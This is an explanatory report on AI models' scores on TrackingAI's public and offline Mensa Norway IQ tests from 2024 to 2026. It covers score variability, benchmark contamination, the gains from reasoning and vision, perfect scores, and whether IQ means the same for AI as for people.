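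This history makes a fall in GPT-5.4 Pro's average slightly more plausible. Chance alone would not explain such a drop, but o1 Pro's scores suggest that TrackingAI's results sometimes change for other reasons. Separate entries are still the more likely explanation, because the 150 and the 145 have different labels.

Gemini 3.1 Pro moved in the other direction. It scored 141 in the April 2026 ranking, and by September 网易 listed it at 145, the same score the leaders had in April. The April entry was labeled "Preview" and 网易's is not, so Google may have improved the model in the meantime. The only change may also have been which seven attempts the average covered. Whatever the reason, a gap that one model can close under almost the same name is weak evidence that xAI and OpenAI were ahead of Google.

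Smaller differences between reports are common. Aigazine's *Grok4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests* puts that model one point lower than the December list does. One point is two or three answers out of 245, and adding a single new attempt to the average can change a score by that much.

The number of attempts behind a new model's score is also uncertain. CryptoSlate described o3's 136 as a seven-run average in the same week that OpenAI released the model. Either TrackingAI ran the test seven times within a few days, or the first published score was based on fewer than seven runs. If TrackingAI did complete seven runs that quickly, it may have done the same for Muse Spark, whose place in the April ranking would then be as reliable as those of the older models.

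### Several entries for one model

TrackingAI often lists one model several times, and this too affects who comes first. The December 2025 list had five entries for GPT-5.2:

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 141 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (Vision) | 135 |
| GPT-5.2 | 126 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (Vision) | 111 |

OpenAI's later models followed the same pattern. CryptoSlate printed a chart with several GPT-5.4 variants near the top of the range. ETtoday listed GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and their vision versions all at 136 on the offline test in July 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna Max somewhere between 117 and 123.

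A developer with more entries has more chances of a lucky score. Suppose a developer has five equally good entries, each with a long-run average of 145 and a standard error of 1.6 points. Chance will put some scores above 145 and others below, and the highest of the five will be about 147 on average. A rival with one equally good entry would average 145. The developer with five entries would usually finish first, by about two points on average, even though its models are no better.

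In practice this advantage is probably smaller, because the entries are seldom equally good. GPT-5.2 Pro's text entry was six points ahead of the next one, so the other four had little chance of overtaking it by luck. The four GPT-5.6 entries at 136 are closer to the imaginary case of equally good entries, but such closely related models may miss the same puzzles, so their scores would rise or fall together.

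The choice of setting matters far more. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 21 points higher than standard GPT-5.2, a difference of seven puzzles per attempt and more than five times the gap between first and third place in the April ranking. A headline that gives the highest of five scores as the IQ of "GPT-5.2" is reporting the result from the setting that uses the most computing power, and most people who use the model will get something weaker.

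Publishing the best result over time has a similar effect to publishing the best of several entries. Outlets are most likely to write about a score when it sets a record, and records tend to come in lucky weeks, so the next scores are often a little lower. The three reports on o3 fit this pattern, with the highest figure in the week of its release and lower ones in June. GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 also made the news as a record, so its long-run average may have been a point or so lower. That would still have put it ahead of both leaders in the April ranking.

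## Could the models have learned the answers in advance?

The models could have learned the answers in advance, since the Mensa Norway puzzles have been on the open web since at least early 2024 and the leading developers do not publish their training data. On Lott's private offline test, the best available check, models usually score 10 to 20 points lower than on the public test, but the strongest still score well above the human average. Recalled answers may therefore have raised the two scores of 145, but they are unlikely to account for most of either.

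### How a public test gets into training data

Contamination occurs when the data used to train a model includes test questions or answers. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages, and the programs that gather those pages can pick up a puzzle test.

A copy of a puzzle without its solution does little to help a model pick the right letter. The solutions come from people who post answer keys or ask in a forum how a particular puzzle works. Those discussions probably concentrate on the hardest puzzles, since few people need help with the first ten. The last few puzzles also decide the order of the top models, so a handful of posted explanations could help a strong model almost as much as a full answer key.

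Text entries have their own contamination risk. A text model receives descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures, so it may not connect a forum post about "the one with the rotating arrows" with TrackingAI's description of the same puzzle. Lott's own writing is a closer match. In his March 2024 post, *AIs ranked by IQ*, he promised readers detailed examples of his verbal descriptions, and at least one other website has a copy of the post. If a model's training data included either page, it may have contained some of the puzzles in nearly the same words that TrackingAI uses.

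A developer can also deliberately prepare a model for a test. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried Gemini 3 before its release and warned that teams can game public benchmarks. He was describing training on material that closely resembles the test questions, which a search for exact copies would miss.

Developers have some reason to care about this test. According to CryptoSlate, leading TrackingAI's public board has competitive value. In November 2025, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, reshared a post about Grok-4's TrackingAI score with the words "Not bad for now", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). His repost shows only interest in the score, and there is no evidence that xAI or any other developer trained a model for the Mensa Norway test.

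### Memorized answers and familiar puzzles

A model that has memorized the answer to puzzle 33 can give the right letter without working out the rule, but this does not help it with any other puzzle. Training on thousands of matrix puzzles can teach a model the kinds of rules that recur across them, such as figures that turn by a fixed step, boxes that combine the two before them, and rows that contain one of each shape. The model can then try these kinds of rules on a new puzzle, though it still has to work out which ones apply.

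A model can get this practice without seeing any Mensa Norway puzzles. A computer program can generate any number of matrix puzzles from chosen rules, which also determine the answers. A developer can then train a model by rewarding it for every correct solution. A model might work through millions of puzzles this way, compared with a few hundred for a person who practices.

A private test can detect memorized answers, but not practice on similar puzzles. If Lott writes a new puzzle of a familiar type, a model can't recall its answer but can still use what it has learned from others like it. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI has acknowledged that keeping the questions private does not exclude indirect exposure or general familiarity with the format.

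PsyPost contrasts exams in specialized subjects, which a model can pass by recalling facts from its training data, with cognitive tests of abstract reasoning. Contamination blurs that distinction, because once someone has posted the solution to a reasoning puzzle, a model can recall that solution too.

### The offline test

Lott created the second test in September 2024, after OpenAI's o1 scored about 120 on the public one, to find out whether o1 had already seen the puzzles. The Deep Dive names Lott as the test's author, but *AI took a huge leap in IQ*, an article about o3's results, credits "researchers at MaximumTruth.org", the site of Lott's newsletter, so he may have had help.

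The length of the offline test is uncertain. CryptoSlate reported that it has 100 pattern-recognition questions, but no other account confirms the number, and the same article appears to have confused TrackingAI's IQ instructions with those of its political quiz. At the public test's rate of three IQ points per answer, 100 questions would cover 300 points, so a test that long would need a different conversion. Jaš gives the offline range as roughly 60 to 150, which is close to the 35-question public test's range of 63.5 for random guessing to 151 for a perfect result. The two tests may therefore have the same length and scale, although a rough range is weak evidence.

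TrackingAI puts both tests on a scale with a human average of 100, but no account explains how Lott found that average for questions he has kept private. *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that he designed the private test to be as difficult as Mensa Norway's. To confirm this, he would need to give both tests to the same people and compare their results, and no account mentions such a trial.

In later reports, CryptoSlate (April 2026) called the offline test harder, and *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, described it as the hardest and most cheat-proof of TrackingAI's questions. Neither report gives a reason. If the writers called the test harder because models score lower on it, that description cannot explain the lower scores.

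The "offline" test is also not fully private. Models such as GPT-5.4 Pro run on computers that their developers control, so TrackingAI has to send a company the questions to test its model. The company doesn't receive the answer key, but it could keep the questions, solve them and use them in training. Nothing suggests that any company has done this, but the risk grows each time TrackingAI reuses a question.

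Lott may have replaced the questions. Aigazine called the test "brand-new" in an article on Grok-4 published no earlier than late 2025, more than a year after o1 took the first version, though the writer may not have known about the earlier results. If Lott did replace them, offline scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

### Scores on both tests

In the first comparison, in September 2024, every model did worse on the offline test, but o1 still had a large lead, according to the newsletter What's brewing in AI. The table shows later scores, which come from CryptoSlate (April 2025), Aigazine (Grok-4), Ullah's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 142 on Mensa Norway IQ test* (Gemini 3 Pro) and ETtoday (July 2026).

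| Model | Date | Public test | Offline test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| o1 Pro | April 2025 | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro (Vision) | April 2025 | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Grok-4 Expert Mode | around November 2025 | 136 | 126 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | by January 2026 | 142 | about 130 | about 12 |
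| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | April 2026 | 145 | not reported | n/a |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision) | April 2026 | 145 | not reported | n/a |
| Claude 5 Fable | July 2026 | not reported | 130 | n/a |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | not reported | 136 | n/a |

The date for Grok-4 is an inference from IBTimes UK, which reported a TrackingAI score of 126 for the model in November 2025 without saying which test it came from. Readers who compare that score with Grok-4.20's 145 could mistakenly conclude that the Grok models gained 19 points in five months, when the gain on the public test was eight or nine.

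GPT-5.6's 136 was the highest offline score reported by July 2026. If Lott's scale matches the general population, about one person in 122 would score as high. The vision versions, which read the puzzles as images, scored as high as the text ones. ETtoday called GPT-5.6 the first model to pass 130 on this test. That is consistent with Gemini 3 Pro's "about 130" if Gemini reached 130 without passing it.

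Offline scores have risen a lot. Diakov's *AI models hit 98th percentile* gives 92 as the best score two years before an unnamed AI first reached Mensa's level, and *AI took a huge leap in IQ* similarly lists no model above 90 in 2024. In September 2025, Jaš extended the offline trend in a straight line and projected 140 for June 2026, only four points above GPT-5.6's July score. Memorized Mensa Norway answers can't explain any of this rise, because they don't help with Lott's puzzles.

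### How many answers would a model need to know?

The difference between a model's two scores gives a rough idea of how much it would have to have memorized. Assume that the two tests are equally hard and use the same scale, and that the model solves any public puzzle it hasn't memorized at the same rate as the offline ones. Let *P* be its right answers on the public test and *O* the number out of 35 that its offline score represents. Then:

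**memorized puzzles = 35 × (P − O) ÷ (35 − O)**

o3's public score of 136 means 30 right answers, and its offline score of 116 means about 23.3. To explain that difference, o3 would need to have memorized about 20 of the 35 public puzzles, because it would have solved two-thirds of those 20 anyway. If it had memorized only puzzles that it couldn't otherwise solve, seven would be enough. Llama 4 Maverick, with 20 right answers on the public test and 17 on the offline test, would need about six memorized puzzles, or three if it couldn't otherwise solve any of them.

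These numbers depend on the tests being equally hard, which nobody has shown. If Lott's puzzles were harder than he intended, or his conversion gave too few points, the same differences would appear even if the models had memorized no answers. If the offline scale scored models 12 points too low, that would explain all or nearly all of the difference for Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and more than half of it for o3.

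### Evidence for memorized answers

A harder test should lower the scores of similar models by similar amounts, while memorized answers can help one model much more than another. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick are useful to compare because neither is a reasoning model and their public scores were only 11 points apart. GPT-4o lost 31 points on the offline test, and Llama lost nine. If the offline test has 35 questions, the standard error of the difference between these losses is about six points, so luck is unlikely to explain the 22-point difference.

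GPT-4o scored 64 on the offline test, which is also what a random guesser would get if the scales match. Yet it solved about 16 of the public puzzles. Someone who knew several of the answers but couldn't solve new puzzles would show the same pattern.

There are two reasons for caution. GPT-4o's public score had risen by 14 points by December 2025, and nobody has explained why, so a single pair of its scores may not be typical. The offline test may also have fewer easy puzzles than the public one, in which case GPT-4o, the weaker of the two models, could have scored no better than guessing while Llama still solved some puzzles.

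Jaš sees other signs of contamination in TrackingAI's data. Older models compare well with newer ones on the public test, while nearly all the top offline scores belong to recent models. Jaš suggests that the older models' training data may have included the Mensa Norway questions. But newer models' data could have included them at least as easily, since the questions stayed online and people kept writing about them. The limit on public scores would also narrow the gap between older and newer models as the best ones approached it.

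Jaš's other sign is that scores rose faster on the public test than on the offline one. By the paper's figures, the best public score rose from about 80 to 140 between May 2024 and September 2025, and the best offline score rose from about 70 to 125. The difference between a 60-point gain and a 55-point gain is too small to support the argument when all four figures are approximate. Jaš also estimates that scores on both tests rose by roughly 20 points in the last six months of that period.

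### Evidence against

The four text entries from April 2025 finished in the same order on both tests: o3, o1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro also beat Grok-4 on both. If public scores mainly reflected how many answers each model had memorized, there would be no reason for the same models to lead on puzzles they had never seen. Aigazine took Grok-4's 126 as proof that the model was not repeating memorized patterns. That inference is reasonable for the 126, but it does not explain the ten additional points Grok-4 scored on the public test.

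In March 2024, when the puzzles were already public, GPT-4 got only 13 of them right from Lott's descriptions, and most of the other models did worse. So having the test on the web was evidently not enough to give those models the answers. Later models may have had more help, because they could also train on what people wrote about Lott's experiments.

The vision version of o1 Pro scored 11 points higher on the offline test than on the public one, so the offline test is not harder for every entry. Its pictures may be easier to read. The result also suggests that o1 Pro could not recall many answers from the public pictures, although it might have recognized some puzzles from their descriptions.

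The text version of o1 Pro scored 15 points lower on the offline test than on the public one. The wording could explain part of that gap, since Lott may have described the public puzzles more helpfully than his own offline ones. In that case, text entries would do better on the public test even if no model had seen it before.

### The April 2026 leaders

No published account gives an offline score for Grok-4.20 or GPT-5.4 Pro from April 2026. If GPT-5.6 was the first model to score above 130 offline, as ETtoday reported in July, then any earlier offline scores for the two April leaders were at most 130. TrackingAI may not have given them the offline test.

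The difference between each leader's public and offline scores would then be at least 15 points, and at least 20 for the text version of GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 150 on the public test in early April. By the formula above, a leader at 145 would need to have memorized 25 or more of the 35 puzzles, or at least the right five. An offline score of 130 would also be much less exceptional in human terms, since about one person in 44 scores that high, compared with one in 741 for 145.

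This limit makes it harder to argue that the gap between public and offline scores has been disappearing. The gap fell from 20 points for o3 to 10 for Grok-4 and about 12 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the April leaders apparently reversed the trend. Between late 2025 and early April 2026, the best public score rose from 142 to 150 while the best offline score stayed at about 130. Part of the public gain may therefore come from models memorizing the answers to those 35 puzzles or training on very similar ones. The gap may also have widened because TrackingAI may never have given the most expensive models the offline test.

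A smaller difference between public and offline scores in later results would be weak evidence that contamination had declined. The maximum score on the public test is 151, so a model that scores 136 offline can score at most 15 points higher on the public test, however many answers it has memorized.

### Checking with altered puzzles

A more direct check would be to change the public puzzles slightly and see whether the scores fall. In the invented puzzle from earlier, for example, the rows contained one, two and three shapes, and the answer was C, three black triangles. Shuffling the options would expose a model that had memorized only the letter. Replacing the triangles with stars would make the puzzle harder to recognize but leave the reasoning the same.

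A stricter check would reverse the numbers, so that each row runs from three shapes down to one. The correct answer would then be E, a single black triangle. A model that had memorized the original solution might still choose C, while one that worked out the rule should find the new answer as easily as the old one.

TrackingAI could run this check without a new norm group, because it would compare each model only with itself. If a leading model fell from 145 on the original puzzles to 130 on altered ones, it would make five more mistakes per attempt, or 35 more over seven attempts. Chance would almost never produce a drop that large. None of the accounts of the April ranking mentions such a test.

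Google has done something similar with other kinds of questions. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a test of whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations. A model can be inconsistent even when the question stays the same, so only a higher error rate on the variations than on the retries would suggest that it had relied on memory.

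## How did scores climb from guessing level to the ceiling?

The top result on the public Mensa Norway test rose from just over 100 in March 2024 to 151, a perfect score, in September 2026. Two advances explain most of the rise. From September 2024, the leading models reasoned at length before answering, and from late 2025, some could reliably read the puzzles as pictures.

| Date | Best reported entry | Score | Wrong answers per attempt |
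|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | just over 100 | about 16.5 |
| September 2024 | o1 | 121 | 10 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | 1.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | 0.3 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (Vision) | 151 | 0 |

Lott tested Claude 3 himself. The later results come from The Deep Dive (September 2024), CryptoSlate (April 2025), Analytics Vidhya (December 2025), CryptoSlate again (April 2026) and 网易 (September 2026). The last column uses the scoring formula given earlier.

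Measured by mistakes, progress sped up until almost none remained. o1 made about 40% fewer mistakes than Claude 3, o3 made half as many as o1, and GPT-5.2 Pro made about a quarter as many as o3. The gains in points shrank from about 20 to 15, 11, 3 and finally 1 as fewer unsolved puzzles remained.

### Early 2024: pictures, then words

Language models that did well on other parts of IQ tests struggled with matrix puzzles. In March 2023, according to 网易, a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of the Wechsler test, a standard intelligence test for adults. It scored a verbal IQ of 155 on questions about vocabulary and general knowledge, yet it could not name the father of Sebastian's children. The psychologist had to leave out the nonverbal part because ChatGPT could not see or handle the material.

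A year later some chatbots accepted images, and Lott tried them on picture puzzles. Google's Gemini Advanced answered the first and easiest Mensa Norway puzzle with a string of equations like "A + B = C", although the puzzle has no arithmetic. In another answer, a model misidentified all six options. GPT-4 got about 39 of 196 questions right in these early trials, compared with about 34 expected from random guessing. Guessing scores typically vary by about five on a test that long, so GPT-4's result is no real evidence that it could solve the puzzles.

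With Lott's verbal descriptions, the same model answered 26 of 70 questions correctly over two attempts, an average of 13 per attempt. Guessing would get about 12 of the 70 right, and luck would almost never produce a difference that large.

These figures roughly show how much of GPT-4's failure came from poor vision. If GPT-4 was only guessing at the pictures, it would have got about 6 of the 35 right and missed 29. With the descriptions, it got 7 of those 29 right, about a quarter. It still missed the other 22, so weak reasoning was the larger problem in early 2024.

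Other models gained less from the descriptions, and the weakest still scored no better than random guessing. Anthropic released Claude 3 while Lott was writing up his results, and it became the first model he tested to score above 100. It must have averaged at least 18.5 correct answers over its two attempts, since the average could only move in steps of half an answer. Lott was amazed by the score, but according to 网易 he still concluded at the time that AI lacked a human's general intelligence.

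### What changed with reasoning models

The Deep Dive reported that models made little progress over the next few months. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 puzzles right, which Lott called a huge breakthrough.

A language model produces text in small pieces, each depending on everything before it. If it answers immediately, it has to get from the puzzle to a letter in very few steps. A reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes at great length, which it can then build on. It can note that a rule has failed and try another. Developers train models to do this by giving them problems with known answers and rewarding attempts that reach the right answer. Attempts that include checking succeed more often, so the training makes checking more common.

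This invented puzzle shows why checking helps:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | ● | ● ● | ● ● ● |
| **Middle** | ● ● ● | ● | ● ● ● ● |
| **Bottom** | ● ● | ● ● ● | ? |

The options are boxes with one to six dots. In the top row, each box has one dot more than the box before it. The bottom row seems to continue in the same way, with two dots, then three, so a solver in a hurry will choose four. The middle row rules this out, because it goes from three dots down to one. A solver who checks each idea against both complete rows would work through something like this:

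| Rule tried | Top row (1, 2, 3) | Middle row (3, 1, 4) | Dots in the missing box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each box adds one dot | fits | fails | 4 |
| Each row has one, two and three dots | fits | fails | 1 |
| The first two boxes add up to the third | fits | fits | 5 |

All three rules fit the top row, and each gives a different answer. Only the last rule also fits the middle row, so the answer is five.

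Writing out the steps helps even more on puzzles that combine several rules. Suppose the figures in a puzzle vary in number, shading and rotation, and each feature has five plausible rules. There are 125 possible combinations (5 × 5 × 5), but a solver who works out one feature at a time and writes down each result has to check at most 15 rules.

Working through puzzles this way takes time. ARC Prize, an organization that tests AI models on colored grid puzzles, found that o1 needed 70 hours for 400 puzzles, or ten and a half minutes each, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 30 minutes, or four and a half seconds each. At o1's pace, a test-taker would finish two Mensa Norway puzzles in the 25 minutes that people get for all 35. The comparison is rough because the grid puzzles are different and o1's servers may have been slow when the model was new. Still, o1 probably could not have earned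 its score of 121 within the human time limit.

ARC Prize also describes an OpenAI chart on which accuracy rises by about the same amount each time a model uses twice as much computing power to answer. Each further gain therefore takes more computing power than the last. This is why developers sell slow, expensive settings such as GPT-5.4 Pro alongside their standard models.

### How much of the gain came from reasoning?

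o1 differed from earlier models in more than its reasoning, so its score alone cannot show what caused the jump. Pairs of closely related models give a better comparison. The table uses TrackingAI's text scores from 13 June 2025 and from Analytics Vidhya's December list.

| Date | Standard model | Reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Grok-3: 97 | Grok-3 Think: 111 | 14 |
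| June 2025 | DeepSeek V3: 97 | DeepSeek R1: 105 | 8 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3: 103 | DeepSeek R1: 109 | 6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2: 126 | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 141 | 15 |

The reasoning model scored higher in all four pairs, by two to five puzzles. The smallest differences could partly be luck, but luck is unlikely to have favored the same side every time. Making a model bigger evidently did not substitute for training it to reason, since GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model without this training, scored only 97 in June 2025, when o3 scored 133.

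Two scores from the June list contradict the pattern. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 126, but o4-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer, scored 90. A fault in how TrackingAI ran the model or read its answers seems the more likely cause, since longer reasoning can lead a model to wrong answers but would not easily account for a loss of 12 puzzles.

Reasoning explains only part of the rise. Standard GPT-5.2 scored 126 in December 2025, five points more than o1 had scored with reasoning 15 months earlier. The standard model may have received some of the same training, or it may have been a better model to start with.

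The method spread quickly to other developers. o1's 121 was the highest score in the world in September 2024. By December 2025, ten entries on Analytics Vidhya's list had beaten it, including Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 124. By September 2026, according to 网易, many models had passed 140 and Chinese models were among the leaders.

### Why vision scores stayed low

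Better reasoning did little for models that had to work from the pictures. Grok-3 Think scored 111 from text in June 2025, but its vision version was still at guessing level in Voronoi's list, as was GPT-4o's. Grok-3 Think could evidently find many of the rules when someone described the figures, but that didn't help when it misread them.

As reasoning improved, poor vision therefore came to account for most of the missed puzzles. In 2024, the descriptions recovered about a quarter of the puzzles that GPT-4 missed from pictures. In April 2025, o1 Pro's vision version missed almost 22 puzzles, and its text version solved 12 more, a gain equal to 55% of those misses. For o3 in June, the share was 72%.

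In June 2025, o3's vision score was 86, the same as o1 Pro's in April. CryptoSlate had written in April that image-reading models generally scored lower than their text versions, but that o3 read images well enough to break the trend. The best vision entry on the June list was Claude-4 Sonnet at 97, just below the human average.

The way models process images helps explain these failures. They usually divide a picture into small squares and convert each one into numbers. These numbers normally keep enough detail to recognize a dog or a street, but they can lose the difference between a figure and a slightly rotated copy of it. That seldom matters in a photograph, but the rule in a matrix puzzle can depend entirely on a slight rotation.

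Small errors also add up, because each puzzle has many figures. A three-by-three puzzle has eight filled boxes and six options, so a model has to read 14 figures. Suppose that it reads each one correctly with probability *r*, reasons perfectly when it has read all 14 correctly, and otherwise guesses. Its chance of solving the puzzle is then:

**chance of solving = *r*¹⁴ + (1 − *r*¹⁴) ÷ 6**

| Figures read correctly | Puzzles with all 14 read correctly | Expected score |
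|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 67 |
| 90% | 23% | 84 |
| 95% | 49% | 106 |
| 99% | 87% | 140 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 150 |

These assumptions are a simplification, since a solver can sometimes find the answer despite misreading a box. But they show how a model that reads nine out of ten figures correctly can still score far below the human average, and how a modest improvement in reading can raise its score sharply. Under these assumptions, o3's score of 86 corresponds to reading about 91% of figures correctly, and GPT-5.2 Pro's 135 to about 98.6%.

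### How vision caught up

The vision scores rose as steeply as this calculation suggests. The table compares the best reported text entry with the best vision entry on four dates.

| Date | Best text score | Best vision score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 133 (o3) | 97 (Claude-4 Sonnet) | 36 |
| December 2025 | 147 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 135 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 12 |
| April 2026 | 150 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 145 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 5 |
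| September 2026 | 151 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 151 (GPT-6 Astra) | 0 |

Between June and December 2025, the best vision score rose by 38 points and the best text score by 14. The gap later narrowed partly because text entries were near the test's maximum and had almost no room left to improve. The maximum cannot explain the rise in vision scores, which amounts to 18 more puzzles solved per attempt in 15 months.

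Progress was uneven across models. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 30 points lower from images than from text. Gemini 3 Pro Preview dropped 18 points, from 141 to 123, although Analytics Vidhya wrote that using images did not lower its performance. GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses the most computing power of the three, dropped only 12 points. Perhaps it used some of that power to process the images again, but no published account explains why its drop was smaller.

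No vision entry ranked above fifth in the lists published in 2025, but GPT-5.4 Pro reached the top in April 2026 working from the images. It scored higher than every text entry on the December list except GPT-5.2 Pro. By July, according to ETtoday, the vision and text versions of GPT-5.6 were level on the offline test too, so the improvement extended beyond the public pictures.

### Lott's forecast

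After o1's result in September 2024, Lott predicted that AIs would start "breaking 140 IQ in 2026", according to The Deep Dive. On the public test, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had all passed 140 by 20 December 2025, slightly sooner than he predicted. Jaš puts the best score at around 140 as early as September 2025.

Lott's forecast was good because it allowed for slower progress, which is what happened. The best score had risen by about 20 points in the six months before the forecast. At that rate, it would have reached 140 by the spring of 2025, when o3 was at 136.

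The forecast looks less accurate if he also meant the offline test. The Deep Dive put AI's IQ between 100 and 120 at the time, which seems to cover o1's results on both tests. The best offline score reported by July 2026 was 136, still short of 140 with five months of the year left.

Jaš's forecasts for the public test went wrong much sooner. The paper's straight-line forecast ignores the test's maximum score and reaches 160 in May 2026. Jaš also used a jump-diffusion model, a method from finance for prices that drift gradually and sometimes jump. It suits scores that jump when a new kind of AI model comes out, but it also had no upper limit, so its 100 simulated paths averaged about 170 by late 2026.

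The straight line's starting point is also doubtful. Jaš puts the best score in May 2024 at about 80, although Claude 3 had passed 100 two months earlier. The line doesn't reach 100 until December 2024, three months after o1 scored 121. Starting too low makes the later rise look steeper than it was.

### Perfect scores in September 2026

On 26 September 2026, 网易 reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and the vision version of GPT-6 Astra had solved all 35 puzzles in each of their last seven attempts, a total of 245 correct answers per model.

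The best score rose by about 50 points between March 2024 and September 2026, or 16 to 17 more puzzles solved. NetEase (网易) described the change as a rise from 64 to 151, but it compared one of the weakest models at the start with the strongest at the end.

Few models could solve the hardest questions. Five had solved question 35, and only two had solved question 33. A perfect score requires both, so the two that solved question 33 must be the two at 151. Missing question 33 was enough to keep every other model at 148 or below, including the three that solved question 35.

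These counts also help explain what happened to GPT-5.4 Pro's 150. GPT-5.4 Pro made only two or three mistakes in seven attempts, so it must have solved question 33 at least four times, which is enough to be included in the September count. Its absence from that count suggests that TrackingAI had removed the text entry or that its results had changed.

网易 names only the vision version of GPT-6 Astra. If TrackingAI also tested a text version, that version must have missed question 33, which would reverse the 2025 pattern. This could happen if the written description of the puzzle leaves out a detail in the picture or makes it harder to notice.

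A model could get seven perfect results and still miss a question later. If it always solved the other 34 puzzles but solved question 33 only 65% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of seven perfect results in a row (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05), and its long-run average would be about 150. More importantly, the test can no longer distinguish the two leaders from each other or from any stronger model. TrackingAI's chart marks 151 as the highest possible score "for now".

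Future perfect scores will also be weaker evidence of reasoning. 网易 printed question 33 with its correct answer, so a model trained on a copy of the article could reproduce the answer to a puzzle that almost every other model had got wrong.

A one-line item in DoNews' *ClaudeFable5.1* (2026), a Chinese news feed, repeats the two perfect scores and says that a new confidential set of puzzles confirmed the models' real reasoning ability. The item's headline makes the same "64 to 151" comparison as 网易's article, so it probably summarizes that article and offers no independent confirmation. DoNews gives no scores from the confidential puzzles, and it is unclear whether they replaced Lott's earlier offline test.

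## Does an IQ score mean the same thing for an AI as for a person?

Nobody has shown that an IQ score means the same thing for an AI as for a person. A short puzzle test is informative about a person because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Language models show the same pattern, in some samples more strongly than people do, but partly because those samples mix small, old models with large, new ones. The largest studies of the pattern also included no matrix puzzles. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 145 therefore means that it got about 33 answers right, but it doesn't support the predictions that psychologists can make from the same score in a person.

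### Why a short puzzle test is informative about people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to have a good memory and to see quickly how shapes fit together. The strength of this relationship is measured by a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of results are unrelated and 1 when they match a straight-line increase exactly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's results on a wide range of mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

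Psychologists call the shared part of these results the general factor, or *g*. They estimate it with factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many tests. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If two tests have nothing in common except the general factor, then:

**correlation between two tests = loading of the first × loading of the second**

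Two tests with loadings of 0.7 would correlate at 0.49. Variance measures how much people's results on a test differ, and squaring the test's loading gives the share of that variance the factor accounts for, which here is also 49%. Across whole sets of tests, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

Matrix puzzles measure fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge. Psychologists like them because tests of fluid reasoning often have the highest loadings on the general factor. When Gignac analyzed several large sets of tests, arithmetic had the highest loading, so matrix puzzles are a good indicator of the general factor but not clearly the best.

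The correlation also determines how much a puzzle score can predict. If *r* is the correlation between two tests that both use the IQ scale, then:

**expected score on the second test = 100 + *r* × (score on the first − 100)**

If matrix puzzles correlate at 0.5 with another test, people who score 145 on the puzzles would average about 122 on the other test, and about two-thirds of them would score between 110 and 135. So even for people, a single puzzle test predicts other scores only loosely. A full set of tests is a better predictor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with each other, and that the general factor strongly predicts job performance, education and health.

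Psychologists disagree about what lies behind the factor. Spearman suggested it was a kind of mental energy. Others argue that every test draws on many small processes and results correlate because different tests share some of them. The predictions work whichever view is right because they depend only on the correlations, but researchers measured those correlations in people.

### A verbal IQ of 155

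The 2023 test of ChatGPT shows what can happen when someone makes the same prediction for a language model. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen explains how he arrived at a verbal IQ of 155. He gave ChatGPT questions from five of the six verbal subtests of the Wechsler test: vocabulary, similarities, comprehension, general knowledge and arithmetic. He left out the sixth, in which people repeat strings of digits, because he thought the chatbot had no short-term memory to test. ChatGPT got full marks for similarities and general knowledge, and solved every arithmetic problem he gave it.

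The marking scheme helped ChatGPT, which gives long, detailed answers to almost everything. Explaining "gadget" as a thing like a phone earns one point, while a fuller definition earns two. Roivainen had once taken the test himself and scored lower, which he put down mainly to his very brief answers. A person who gives a fuller answer probably understands the word better, but a chatbot may do so only because it tends to write at length.

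Roivainen then reasoned about ChatGPT as he would about a patient. Verbal IQ and overall IQ correlate highly among the 2,450 Americans in the test's norm group, so ChatGPT appeared very intelligent by human standards. Yet ChatGPT failed the riddle about the father of Sebastian's children, replying that it could not tell which Sebastian he meant. He concluded that IQ tests alone cannot measure every aspect of intelligence.

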